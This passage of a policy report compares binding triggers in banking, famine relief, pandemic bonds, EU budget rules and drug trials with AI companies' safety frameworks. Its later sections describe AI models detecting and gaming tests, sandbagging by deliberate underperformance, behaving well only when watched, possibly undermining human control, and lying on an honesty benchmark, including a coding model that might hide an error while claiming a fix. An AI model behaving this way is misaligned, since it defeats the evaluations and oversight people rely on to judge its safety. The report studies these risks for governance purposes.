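The same weakness appeared again in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank collapsed. GAO notes that both had strong capital the year before. Regulators had identified problems as early as 2018 but did not force the banks to fix them. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that the Federal Reserve's procedures often had no measurable criteria for moving from a criticism to an enforcement action. The failures may cost the insurance fund $22.5 billion. Since the 1990s, GAO and others have asked for triggers based on something other than capital, but Congress had not acted on the latest request by February 2026.

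### Famine relief

Relief agencies classify an area as being in famine when at least a fifth of households have almost no food, at least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished, and at least two in every 10,000 people die each day. This precise definition guards against exaggerated claims of famine, but people are already dying in large numbers by the time an area meets it.

In August 2010, FEWS NET, a forecasting service funded by the US government, predicted poor rains in Somalia, according to the Center for Global Development's *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (2011). FEWS NET's own *When early warning is not enough* (2012) reports that the service kept warning for 11 months and, in March 2011, warned specifically of famine. The humanitarian system mobilised only after the UN declared famine in parts of southern Somalia on 20 July 2011, according to the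 Rockefeller Foundation.

About 258,000 people (range 244,000 to 273,000) died because of the emergency in Somalia between October 2010 and April 2012, and about half of them were under five. ENN's *Mortality in Somalia during food insecurity and famine (2010-2012)* adds that deaths began to rise in late 2010. They peaked at about 30,000 a month between May and August 2011 (FEWS NET, 2013), so famine was declared in the middle of the worst period. Philippe Lazzarini, then the UN's humanitarian coordinator for Somalia, acknowledged that "we could have done more before famine was declared" (UN News, *Somalia famine killed nearly 260,000 people, half of them children*, 2013).

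Donors had never agreed to take any particular action when FEWS NET issued a warning or the UN declared a famine, so nobody had broken a promise. There were also obstacles besides money. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south and had expelled many aid agencies, and US officials worried that aid would reach it. Governments also had little to lose by waiting. According to a GSDRC summary, a research project that led to Chatham House's *Managing Famine Risk* found that governments would act early only if they expected a political reward for doing so and a penalty for failing to.

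Donors did better in the next major drought, in 2017 and 2018. Without a written rule requiring it, they adopted what they called a "no regret" approach, increasing aid before any declaration and leaving more decisions to staff on the ground. Refugees International's *We Were Warned* credits this approach with saving many lives, but criticizes donors for having gone back to waiting by the following drought.

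In anticipatory action, aid agencies agree in advance on a forecast level that will trigger a response, how much money it will release and how they will use it. In Bangladesh in July 2020, one river forecast put agencies on alert about ten days before the expected flooding. A second, about five days before, triggered the release of $5.2 million from a UN emergency fund, which the UN approved within hours. The World Food Programme then sent about $53 to each of more than 20,000 households, most of them before the flood peaked.

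Ashley Pople and colleagues (2021) compared these households with similar ones that the programme had not reached in time. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood and were still eating better three months later. The programme did not choose the households at random, so some of the difference may have other causes. Bedru Balana and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial in north-eastern Nigeria that compared giving cash before a flood with giving it afterwards. Families who got the money early took more steps to protect themselves, invested more in assets such as livestock, and relied less on harmful ways of coping.

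Both studies support paying early, but floods are an easy case. The water arrives within days of the forecast, and the payment is small. A famine can take a year to develop, often during a war, and agencies might need hundreds of millions of dollars and permission from armed groups to respond. Only a small share of humanitarian money is released this way, so donors have yet to show that they would bind themselves to much larger payments.

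### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

Money committed in advance does not help much if the conditions for releasing it are too strict. After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, the World Bank set up a fund to pay poor countries quickly in the next epidemic. In 2017 it sold $320 million of bonds to investors, who received high interest but would lose some or all of their money if an epidemic met the bonds' conditions. Insurance contracts brought the total to $425 million.

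A coronavirus outbreak had to last at least 12 weeks, kill at least 250 people in eligible countries and at least 20 in each of two countries, and still be growing at a specified rate. A private company, AIR Worldwide, checked these conditions using figures from the World Health Organization (WHO). Nobody could waive the conditions because investors had a contract.

The WHO declared an international emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, but the bonds did not pay until AIR confirmed in mid-April that the outbreak met every condition. By then the world had about two million confirmed cases. The bonds paid about $196 million, divided among 64 of the poorest countries. During the Ebola outbreak of 2018 to 2020 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which killed more than 2,200 people, they paid nothing because no second country had enough deaths to trigger a payment. The same fund did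 pay from a separate cash reserve, which officials could use with more discretion.

The economist Olga Jonas, who had worked on pandemics at the World Bank, criticised the bonds in *Nature* in 2019 for paying out only once an outbreak was already large. The strict conditions suited investors, who wanted a small risk of loss that was easy to calculate. But action is most valuable while an outbreak is small, when the number of deaths is a poor guide to what will happen. In 2020 the World Bank dropped its plans for a second issue.

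### Public budgets

The European Union requires member countries to keep their annual budget deficits to 3% of gross domestic product (GDP), apart from small, temporary breaches in exceptional circumstances, but it has rarely penalized countries for exceeding the limit. National statistical offices compile the figures and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, checks them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then recommends what to do, and finance ministers from the member countries decide.

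Germany and France both ran deficits above the EU limit of 3% of GDP in 2002 and 2003. In November 2003 the European Commission asked ministers to give the two countries formal notice, the last step before penalties. Each country was barred from voting on its own case but could vote on the other's. The proposals did not get enough votes, and ministers instead put the procedure on hold. In July 2004 the European Court of Justice annulled that decision because the rules did not allow ministers to suspend the procedure in this way, but it accepted that nobody could make them vote for the Commission's proposals. In 2005 governments rewrote the rules to allow more exceptions and longer deadlines.

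The sovereign debt crisis prompted EU governments to tighten enforcement of their deficit rules in 2011. A fine recommended by the European Commission would now take effect unless a large majority of ministers voted against it, a change meant to stop governments from protecting each other. The first real test came in July 2016, when ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. The Commission could have proposed fines of up to 0.2% of GDP, or around €2 billion for Spain. Instead it recommended fines of zero, citing the countries' economic difficulties and their promises to do better, and ministers agreed. That spring, when asked why the Commission gave France more leeway, its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had answered "because it is France". Making the Commission's recommendations harder to block had little effect when the Commission did not want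 to recommend a penalty.

No country paid a fine for an excessive deficit in the rules' first 25 years. The EU did fine Spain about €19 million in 2015 because officials in the region of Valencia had misreported its finances. Penalising false figures may be easier because nobody has to argue that a struggling government should have less money. False figures can also keep a country from triggering the rules. In October 2009, Greece revised its 2008 deficit from 5.0% to 7.7% of GDP and its 2009 forecast from 3.7% to 12.5%.

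Rules without fines can still affect behavior. *Bunching at 3 Percent* (Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender, 2018) found that EU countries ran fewer large deficits than they probably would have without the 3% deficit limit. They also ran fewer surpluses, because governments treated 3% as a target. Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff (2006) found signs that governments used creative accounting to keep their official deficits down while their debts rose.

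It is hard to tell from comparisons between countries whether strict fiscal rules make governments careful or careful governments adopt strict rules. Friedrich Heinemann and colleagues (2018) combined 30 studies and found that fiscal rules seemed to reduce deficits, but that the effect was weaker in studies that tried harder to account for this problem. The US states provide a better comparison, because almost all have some kind of balanced-budget rule and the rules differ in strength. Henning Bohn and Robert Inman (1996) found that rules requiring only a balanced plan at the start of the year had no effect on deficits. Rules that forbade a deficit at the end of the year reduced them, particularly where voters elected the judges of the state supreme court. Governors and legislators do not appoint these judges, so they have less influence over how the court interprets the rule.

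### Medical trials

Researchers testing a new drug usually check the results before the trial ends, so they can stop if the drug is clearly helping or harming people. Each extra check increases the risk that chance will mislead them, so they decide in advance how strong the evidence must be at each check to stop the trial. They call these levels stopping boundaries.

Suppose researchers plan to enrol 2,000 patients in a trial, give half of them the drug, and check the results after every 500. At each check a statistician calculates z, which is the difference in death rates divided by the amount it would typically vary by chance. With only one check, researchers would usually accept a difference as real if z was above 1.96 or below −1.96. A useless drug would pass that test 5% of the time. With four checks at the same level, it would pass at least once about 12.6% of the time.

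Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 solution is a boundary that is very strict at first and then relaxes. With four equally spaced checks, z must reach 2.024 × √(4/k) at check k, which gives 4.05, 2.86, 2.34 and 2.02. This keeps the overall chance of a false finding at 5%.

If 50 of the first 250 patients without the drug die, and 30 of the first 250 who take it, the death rates are 20% and 12% and z is about 2.44. That would be enough in a trial with a single check, but it is far below the first boundary of 4.05, so the trial continues. This caution is sensible because ten more deaths among those taking the drug would have halved the difference. If the death rates are the same at the second check, with 100 deaths against 60, z rises to about 3.45, which is above the second boundary of 2.86.

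In most large trials of life-threatening conditions, an independent monitoring board of doctors and statisticians applies the boundary, rather than the sponsor (the company or institute paying for the trial). The board sees the results for each group, which are hidden from the sponsor and the doctors treating the patients, and recommends whether to continue. The sponsor makes the final decision, but if it ignored the board's advice, it would have to explain why to regulators and ethics committees.

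In 1989, the board overseeing the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial recommended stopping part of the trial early because two drugs, encainide and flecainide, appeared to be killing people. The decision changed how doctors treated heart patients. Doctors had widely prescribed the drugs to prevent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and many expected the trial to confirm that they saved lives. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo. Researchers could act on the warning within days because they knew who was taking the drugs and how to contact them.

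Trial boards treat stopping boundaries as guidelines, and US regulators accept this. A boundary usually covers only one outcome, so a drug that reduces deaths might cross it before anyone knows about its long-term side effects. An early result may also conflict with other trials or depend on incomplete records. In a set of trials of the heart-failure drug candesartan, the reduction in deaths crossed the boundary early, but the board chose to continue. By the end, the reduction had shrunk to about 9% and was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. Automatic stopping would have led doctors to overestimate the benefit.

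Officials sometimes act before a trigger is reached. In 2004 the US National Institutes of Health stopped a trial of oestrogen in women who had had hysterectomies, although the results had not crossed a stopping boundary and the monitoring board was divided. Oestrogen raised the risk of stroke and did not seem to protect the heart, so officials saw little reason to keep exposing healthy women to it. Many trials require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. On the night before the Challenger launch, managers instead wanted engineers to prove that launching was dangerous.

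### Six features compared

The table below rates each case on six features that might make a trigger binding. The ratings are rough judgements, and some readers would rate individual cells differently.

| Case | Observable indicator | Independent measurement | Timely | Response funded and rehearsed | Limits on waivers | Cost for evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank capital rules | Yes | Partly, since banks report and examiners check | Late | Yes | Strong | Moderate |
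| Somalia, 2010–11 | Yes | Yes | Warnings early, declaration late | No | None, as nobody had promised a response | Very low |
| Anticipatory action | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Fairly strong | Low |
| Pandemic bonds | Yes | Yes | Late | Funded only | Very strong | High |
| EU deficit rules | Yes | Partly | Late | No | Weak | Low |
| Medical trials | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Weak, but outsiders advise | High |

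Every case had an observable indicator, so a clear number is evidently not enough to ensure a response. Relying on clear numbers may delay action, because the things that are easiest to verify, such as deaths or lost capital, tend to appear after the damage has begun. Anticipatory action avoids this by using a forecast as the indicator. People can check whether a river forecast has reached the agreed level before anyone knows whether the river will flood.

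Who can grant a waiver seems to matter more than how tightly waivers are limited. Trial monitoring boards have wide freedom to depart from a stopping boundary, but their members normally gain nothing from the drug's success. EU finance ministers judge colleagues who may soon judge them. The FDIC has an interest in preventing delay. At an AI company, executives who would lose revenue from a pause often decide whether a threshold applies, which puts them in a position closer to that of the finance ministers.

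Preparation also makes it easier to respond when the time comes. FDIC staff told GAO that the 90-day period gave them time to find buyers for a failing bank and led to higher bids. The money for Bangladesh was already in a UN fund. By contrast, a government that breaks the deficit limit has to raise taxes or cut spending just when it is short of money, and nothing has been done in advance to make either easier.

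Triggers also tend to weaken when they apply to powerful institutions or countries. The banks that failed after going through prompt corrective action were mostly small, with median assets of $263 million. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks with too little capital were more likely to get financial help or extra time. In 2003, smaller EU countries complained that Portugal had made painful cuts to comply with the deficit rules a year before France and Germany escaped them. A rule's record with small organisations may therefore be weak evidence of whether it would hold for the largest AI companies.

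Six cases are too few to show which features make a trigger effective, especially since several of these features tend to occur together. The consequences of responding also differ between cases. Stopping a trial costs a sponsor a great deal, but it rarely threatens a whole industry or a government's chances of re-election.

### When a rigid trigger is wrong

Malawi bought drought insurance for the 2015–16 growing season from African Risk Capacity, an insurer set up by the African Union. The rains failed, and in April 2016 the government declared a state of disaster, with about 6.5 million people needing food. The insurer's computer model put the number affected at about 21,000, too few for any payment. As ActionAid described in *The Wrong Model for Resilience* (2017), the model assumed that farmers had planted a slower-growing maize than most actually had. Malawi was paid $8.1 million only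 because the insurer corrected this assumption, and the money did not arrive until January 2017.

Acting sooner also has drawbacks. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, studied banks that alternated between federal and state examiners. Federal examiners are usually stricter, so chance partly determined which banks had a strict examiner when the 2008 crisis began. Stricter supervision made a bank 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, in a sample where 3.4% of banks failed. Regulators closed these banks about a year sooner, and the failures cost the insurance fund less. But strictly supervised banks lent less, even to kinds of borrowers who were mostly repaying their loans. Correia and colleagues conclude that some temporary leniency may be justified in a crisis.

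Stopping a medical trial when it is best for its patients can leave everyone else with worse information. Dirk Bassler and colleagues (2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early because the treatment appeared to work with 424 completed trials on the same questions. The relative risk of a bad outcome was typically 29% lower in the stopped trials. For example, if completed trials showed that a drug reduced deaths by 20%, the stopped ones would show a reduction of about 43%. Some statisticians objected that the comparison overstates the problem, because trials with unusually good early results are the ones that stop early.

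Deficit rules can do harm by forcing governments to cut spending in a recession. In March 2020, as the pandemic shut down much of Europe's economy, EU finance ministers used a clause that let every member country depart from the normal limits. Governments had added the clause in 2011, so ministers did not have to invent an exception, as they had for two influential members in 2003. But the clause referred only to a "severe economic downturn" and did not specify when the exception would end. The exception stayed in force until the end of 2023.

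## What AI companies' safety policies commit them to

AI companies write their own safety frameworks, just as EU governments wrote the deficit rules that were supposed to restrain them. Two companies can use similar words for quite different commitments. Three of the most detailed documents are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Constantin reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework, which dates from April 2025.

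### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger specifies a kind of harm, a level of capability that would make the harm more likely, a test for that capability, the safeguards the company must then have, the people who decide, and what happens if the safeguards are not ready. OpenAI's trigger for hacking has all six, though some are much firmer than others.

OpenAI limits its framework to severe harm, which it defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets thresholds for a danger only if it can see a plausible path to such harm and can measure a model's progress towards it. The harm must also be one that people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself meet these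 conditions. OpenAI decided that political persuasion does not, and removed it from the framework in 2025.

There are two thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if, given suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

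Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the results with scores it has chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which also considers how reliable the tests were. The group can decide whether a high score means the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial.

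OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, but in April 2025 it had not yet worked out what those should be. Its policy was to "halt further development" until it had specified a standard. Read literally, this would let OpenAI end the halt by writing the standard, although it would then have to meet it. The advisory group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership makes the decisions, and a committee of the board oversees them.

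All three companies have a trigger for AI that automates AI research, which makes it a good place to compare them.

| Part of the trigger | OpenAI (Critical level) | Google DeepMind (automation level 1) | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | New capabilities and risks appear faster than the company can oversee them | AI improves too fast for society to manage | Rapid progress threatens international security |
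| Threshold | A superhuman AI researcher, or major improvements arriving five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | AI can replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI |
| Test | Automated tests and deeper studies | Tests, plus Google's own rate of progress | The company's judgement, based partly on its rate of progress |
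| Safeguard | Not yet specified | Very strong security, if the whole field adopts it, and a written safety case | Security research, monitoring of AI development inside the company, and a published risk report |
| Who decides | Leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | An unnamed "governance function" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Fallback | Halt development until a standard exists | No release or high-risk internal use until the company judges the risk acceptable | Delay, but only in certain competitive situations |

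Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to models that cross the threshold in the table. If a model could help a well-funded team design new biological weapons but could not automate research, Anthropic promises strong protections. If those protections fall short, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing", but it does not promise to delay the model.

### Studies that compare the policies

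METR's December 2025 count is the simplest comparison. It found conditions for halting deployment in nine of twelve policies and for halting development in eight. Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment, Magic and NVIDIA had them only for halting development, and Cohere had neither. METR recorded whether each policy contained a given element and quoted the relevant passage. Such a count doesn't distinguish firm promises from heavily qualified ones, and it goes out of date quickly. METR used a version of Anthropic's policy that still contained the company's original promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces that promise back to the policy's first version, and Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026.

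Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure quality as well in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The researchers, from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how to manage AI risks, turned practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria. They scored twelve frameworks on each criterion and gave reasons for every score. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 51%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying each other.

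Companies had the most to gain from copying each other's practices in governance, where the median score was 20% and the best practices combined would earn 75%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described anything like an executive risk officer. In risk analysis, even the best practices combined would earn only 28%, and every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Companies know how to appoint an auditor, but nobody can reliably calculate how likely a disaster is from a model's test score, so the low scores may reflect a young field as well as a lack of effort.

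For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, covering 37 indicators, and chose for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. They used evidence the institute had gathered up to 3 June 2026, including a survey that five of the companies answered. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally.

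Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. The index is also not fully independent of SaferAI's study, because the institute used SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence to grade the frameworks.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a score for a policy cannot show whether the company follows it. The score may not even show how firmly the company promises to stop. Anthropic came first in both studies, yet one of the institute's experts wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The experts credited Anthropic with detailed definitions, a named officer and outside reviews, but a company can have all of these without promising to stop.

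### Where the wording leaves room

Vague thresholds are the easiest to reinterpret. OpenAI's High level for hacking depends partly on whether a model can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", and people could disagree about which targets count. Google DeepMind instead asks whether a model adds expected harm "at severe scale". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same model could meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's concerns what the model can do and Google DeepMind's concerns what would happen as a result.

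One way to calculate expected harm is to multiply the number of attempted attacks in a year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage from a success. Suppose criminals attempt 10,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. If a model raised the success rate to 3%, it would add $100 million of harm a year. If defenders also used AI to fix flaws faster, so that the rate rose only to 2.1%, the model would add $10 million. A company using a threshold based on harm therefore has to predict how attackers and defenders will behave, and it could choose an optimistic prediction.

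*Unspecified safeguards* let a company decide later which protections to adopt. Google DeepMind writes that its specific mitigations "may be determined when a T/CCL [capability threshold] is reached". This is partly unavoidable, since nobody can be sure today which safeguards will work for next year's models. But a company that designs its safeguards when it has a finished model and waiting customers may be tempted to decide that its existing ones are enough.

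A company can also put *scope limits* on its promises. Google DeepMind's deployment mitigations for models that could help people carry out attacks are "required only for external deployment", so its own staff can use and develop such models without them. It considers background checks and access controls sufficient against misuse by staff. OpenAI is more cautious about internal use. It warns that a model that is good at hacking and can act on its own might get around the company's monitoring, so it requires safeguards against misbehavior by such a model before large-scale internal use. It later interpreted that requirement narrowly for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

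*Marginal-risk and competitor clauses* make a company's duties depend on what others do. Google DeepMind reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and poorly protected, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions restrict OpenAI but still allow a gradual decline. If one rival releases a model with half of OpenAI's protections, OpenAI could reduce its own to slightly more than half, and if another then releases one with a quarter of the original protections, OpenAI could reduce its own again.

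In two situations, Anthropic promises to delay a model that can automate research. If it has clear evidence that "no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will wait until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own measures match theirs. It has made no promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, or if it cannot tell what its competitors are doing.

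Anthropic's rule fits the earlier argument about how much of a pause's benefit rivals would undo, since it commits the company to waiting where waiting would do the most good. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. But if every company adopted this rule and doubted that its rivals would pause, none would have to delay, even if all of them would prefer a general pause. The Future of Life Institute's experts similarly object that such conditions encourage companies to lower their standards together.

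*Leadership discretion* affects how even clear rules are applied. OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The officer and the chief executive together approve model releases and propose changes to the policy. However, when Anthropic's case for continuing relies heavily on marginal risk, the risk report must be approved by both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors.

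Finally, companies can change a trigger before they reach it (*free amendment*). OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected "to further update this Preparedness Framework" before any model reached a Critical level. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the February rewrite, notes that Anthropic could always revise its policy, even though many people had thought of it as a binding commitment.

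Some amendments add obligations. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave the trust the power to demand outside reviews of its risk reports. The effect of others is harder to judge. In July, Anthropic clarified what it means by AI doubling the rate of progress. Suppose the effective scale of AI training normally grows ninefold in a year. Doubling that rate means 81-fold growth in a year, as much as in two normal years. Now suppose other sources of progress slow, so that growth would be only threefold without AI's help, and that help brings it back to ninefold. AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, but this does not count under the July version because the overall rate has not changed.

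Anthropic's reason is that progress would then probably continue at the same pace, whereas the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. That is plausible, and the company admits finding the threshold hard to define. But its promises to delay depend on this definition, so small changes to it matter a great deal. Anthropic at least publishes a log of its amendments. Stelling and colleagues found that when companies don't publish one, outsiders cannot easily tell an honest correction from a weakened promise.

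A company may also keep its most demanding promises out of the document it uses to comply with the law. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic wrote a separate, much thinner framework to satisfy a California law, so its more detailed policy remains voluntary. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate document on its legal duties, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires.

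### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

In April 2026, OpenAI classified its model GPT-5.5 as High for hacking, which meant it needed extra safeguards before release. That month Anthropic had a model, Mythos Preview, that was apparently even better at hacking. It found thousands of previously unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance, for as little as $50 a run, according to the Future of Life Institute. But Anthropic had no formal threshold for hacking that the model could meet. Anterola and colleagues found that an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy had named cyberattacks as a possible danger but put off setting a threshold, and that the February 2026 version dropped the category.

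Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview anyway, mainly to organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in important software. It first offered the public a comparable model in June, when it released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds.

A company can evidently hold back a model without a trigger, so counting triggers may underestimate how careful it will be. Anthropic had other reasons to be careful, including its reputation and the attention of governments. But nobody could have predicted the restriction from its policy. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone, critics who called the decision reckless could not have pointed to a hacking threshold that required it to wait. Anthropic says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, as any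 company is.

The comparison also shows that crossing a threshold may oblige a company to do little. OpenAI's High level requires safeguards, and a company that has them can release the model as planned. Whether GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview posed more risk to the public therefore depended on each model's abilities, how well its safeguards worked, and who had access to it.

### xAI's honesty limit

xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, set a threshold that leaves much less room for interpretation. In August 2025 it adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. The test asks a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then puts it under pressure to say something else, which lets researchers distinguish a lie from a mistake. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, according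 to Gallagher, who wrote about the case for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises.

xAI's explanation was that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit did not apply. There is something to this. The test puts models in situations such as speaking for a company that has something to hide, and a model's behavior there may reveal little about how it writes code. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model, the risk the limit was supposed to address, is arguably more likely with a model that carries out tasks on its own. A dishonest coding model could, for example, tell its user that it had fixed a flaw when it had only hidden the error message.

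Both arguments could be right, in which case xAI needed a better test of honesty for coding models. It could also have written an exception into the policy a week earlier, when nobody would have suspected it of accommodating a particular product. The timing makes the exception look like a reinterpretation of the policy, even if xAI believed its reason.

The numerical limit was still useful because anyone could see that 71.9% exceeded it, so xAI had to explain itself. If the company had promised only "acceptable honesty", there might have been nothing to explain. But no one outside xAI had the authority to reject its explanation. The Future of Life Institute's experts called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because the company has no procedure that connects a breach to a decision about release.

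xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. That may be a coincidence, but a precise limit does give a company a reason to stop improving once it gets there, much as EU governments treated a 3% deficit as a target. The result is also less precise than it looks. On a test with 1,000 questions, a model that lied exactly half the time would usually score between 47% and 53%, so a score of 49% is weak evidence that a model is really within the limit.

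### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind allows for imprecise tests by setting an alert threshold below each of its critical levels. The alert is supposed to go off when a model might reach the critical level before its next full assessment. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for hacking, though not the critical level, and said it would test more often and speed up work on safeguards. It later reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for biological and similar weapons, and released that model with extra protections. In both cases Google responded before the danger was certain, but neither response required it to give up a release.

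Google DeepMind's response plan for an alert also "may include updating the alert threshold" if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This makes sense if the alert was too sensitive. But it could also repeat what happened at NASA, where engineers investigated each new sign of damage to the O-rings and then reclassified it as acceptable. An outsider would need to see the test results and the reasons for the change to know which had happened.

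It is also unclear who at the company could refuse such a change. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new lower thresholds, called tracked levels, but finds the governance section thin. That section is a single paragraph and names no person or committee. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body, if any, could stop a release without the company's executives agreeing.

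Google DeepMind also decides when a changed model needs testing again. On 12 February 2026 Google released an update of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's policy at the time called for a new assessment after a "material increase in performance", so Gallagher's group asked Google whether it had published one. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing assessment applied, and later said Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had already been running on a new model.

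That is an inference from the timing, and Google may well have done enough testing in private. But the April 2026 version gives the company more freedom. Better performance now calls for a new assessment only if Google first judges that the change could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model safe.

### How measurement blurs a trigger

Even a company that wants to apply its threshold strictly has to rely on tests that cannot reliably rule out a danger. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, but it still has to decide how far below a threshold a result must be to conclude that the model has not reached it.

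Fixing the tests in advance would leave less room for argument, but tests go out of date. Anthropic's original policy specified some of its methods, including a buffer for a sixfold increase in the scale of training. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these details with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that fixed tests might miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that researchers did not yet know how large a buffer should be. The new rule rightly puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, but the company decides whether they have met it.

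A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked several models to judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at this. Anthropic says it can't guarantee it will always meet its own recommendations on models that might sabotage its work, partly because such models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

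Models can hide their abilities by deliberately underperforming on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Recognising a test does not mean that a model will cheat on it. In 2024, Teun van der Weij and colleagues instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did so while still performing well on ordinary ones. Because the models were following instructions, the experiment does not show that a model would sandbag without being told to.

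A high score on a hacking test shows that a model can do those tasks, even if it suspected it was being tested, but a model with a low score may be either incapable or sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. A company can continue if low scores show that a model has not triggered its safety commitments, but those scores are weaker evidence if the model suspected a test. Tests of how a model behaves, as opposed to what it can do, have a similar problem, because the reassuring result is good conduct and a model can behave well because it knows it is being watched.

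OpenAI's answer to sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms on a test, is to use a test that overcomes it or else assume the model is hiding as much ability as is plausible. Suppose the warning score on a hacking test is 60% and a model gets 40%. If testers think it could be hiding up to 25 percentage points, they should treat its score as 65%, which is above the warning score. The rule works only if testers estimate the hidden ability honestly, because an estimate of 15 points would keep the same model below the warning score.

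A company can also write the threshold itself so that uncertainty is enough to meet it. A model reaches Google DeepMind's tracked level for stealth when, without extra safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". For OpenAI's Critical level for hacking, the model has to be able to carry out the attacks. If testers are unsure, the model meets Google DeepMind's threshold, but under OpenAI's they have to decide whether uncertainty is enough. Google DeepMind's required response is fairly undemanding. The company carries out regular risk assessments and adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning, if it finds the risk unacceptable. It has not attached the same wording to an automatic halt, where a false alarm would be much more disruptive.

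## Anthropic's pause commitment from 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy in which it promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In May 2025 it acted on one of the policy's thresholds without pausing, and in February 2026 it removed the promise. Nine months later it announced that it had delayed training its next model anyway.

### The original promise and its exception

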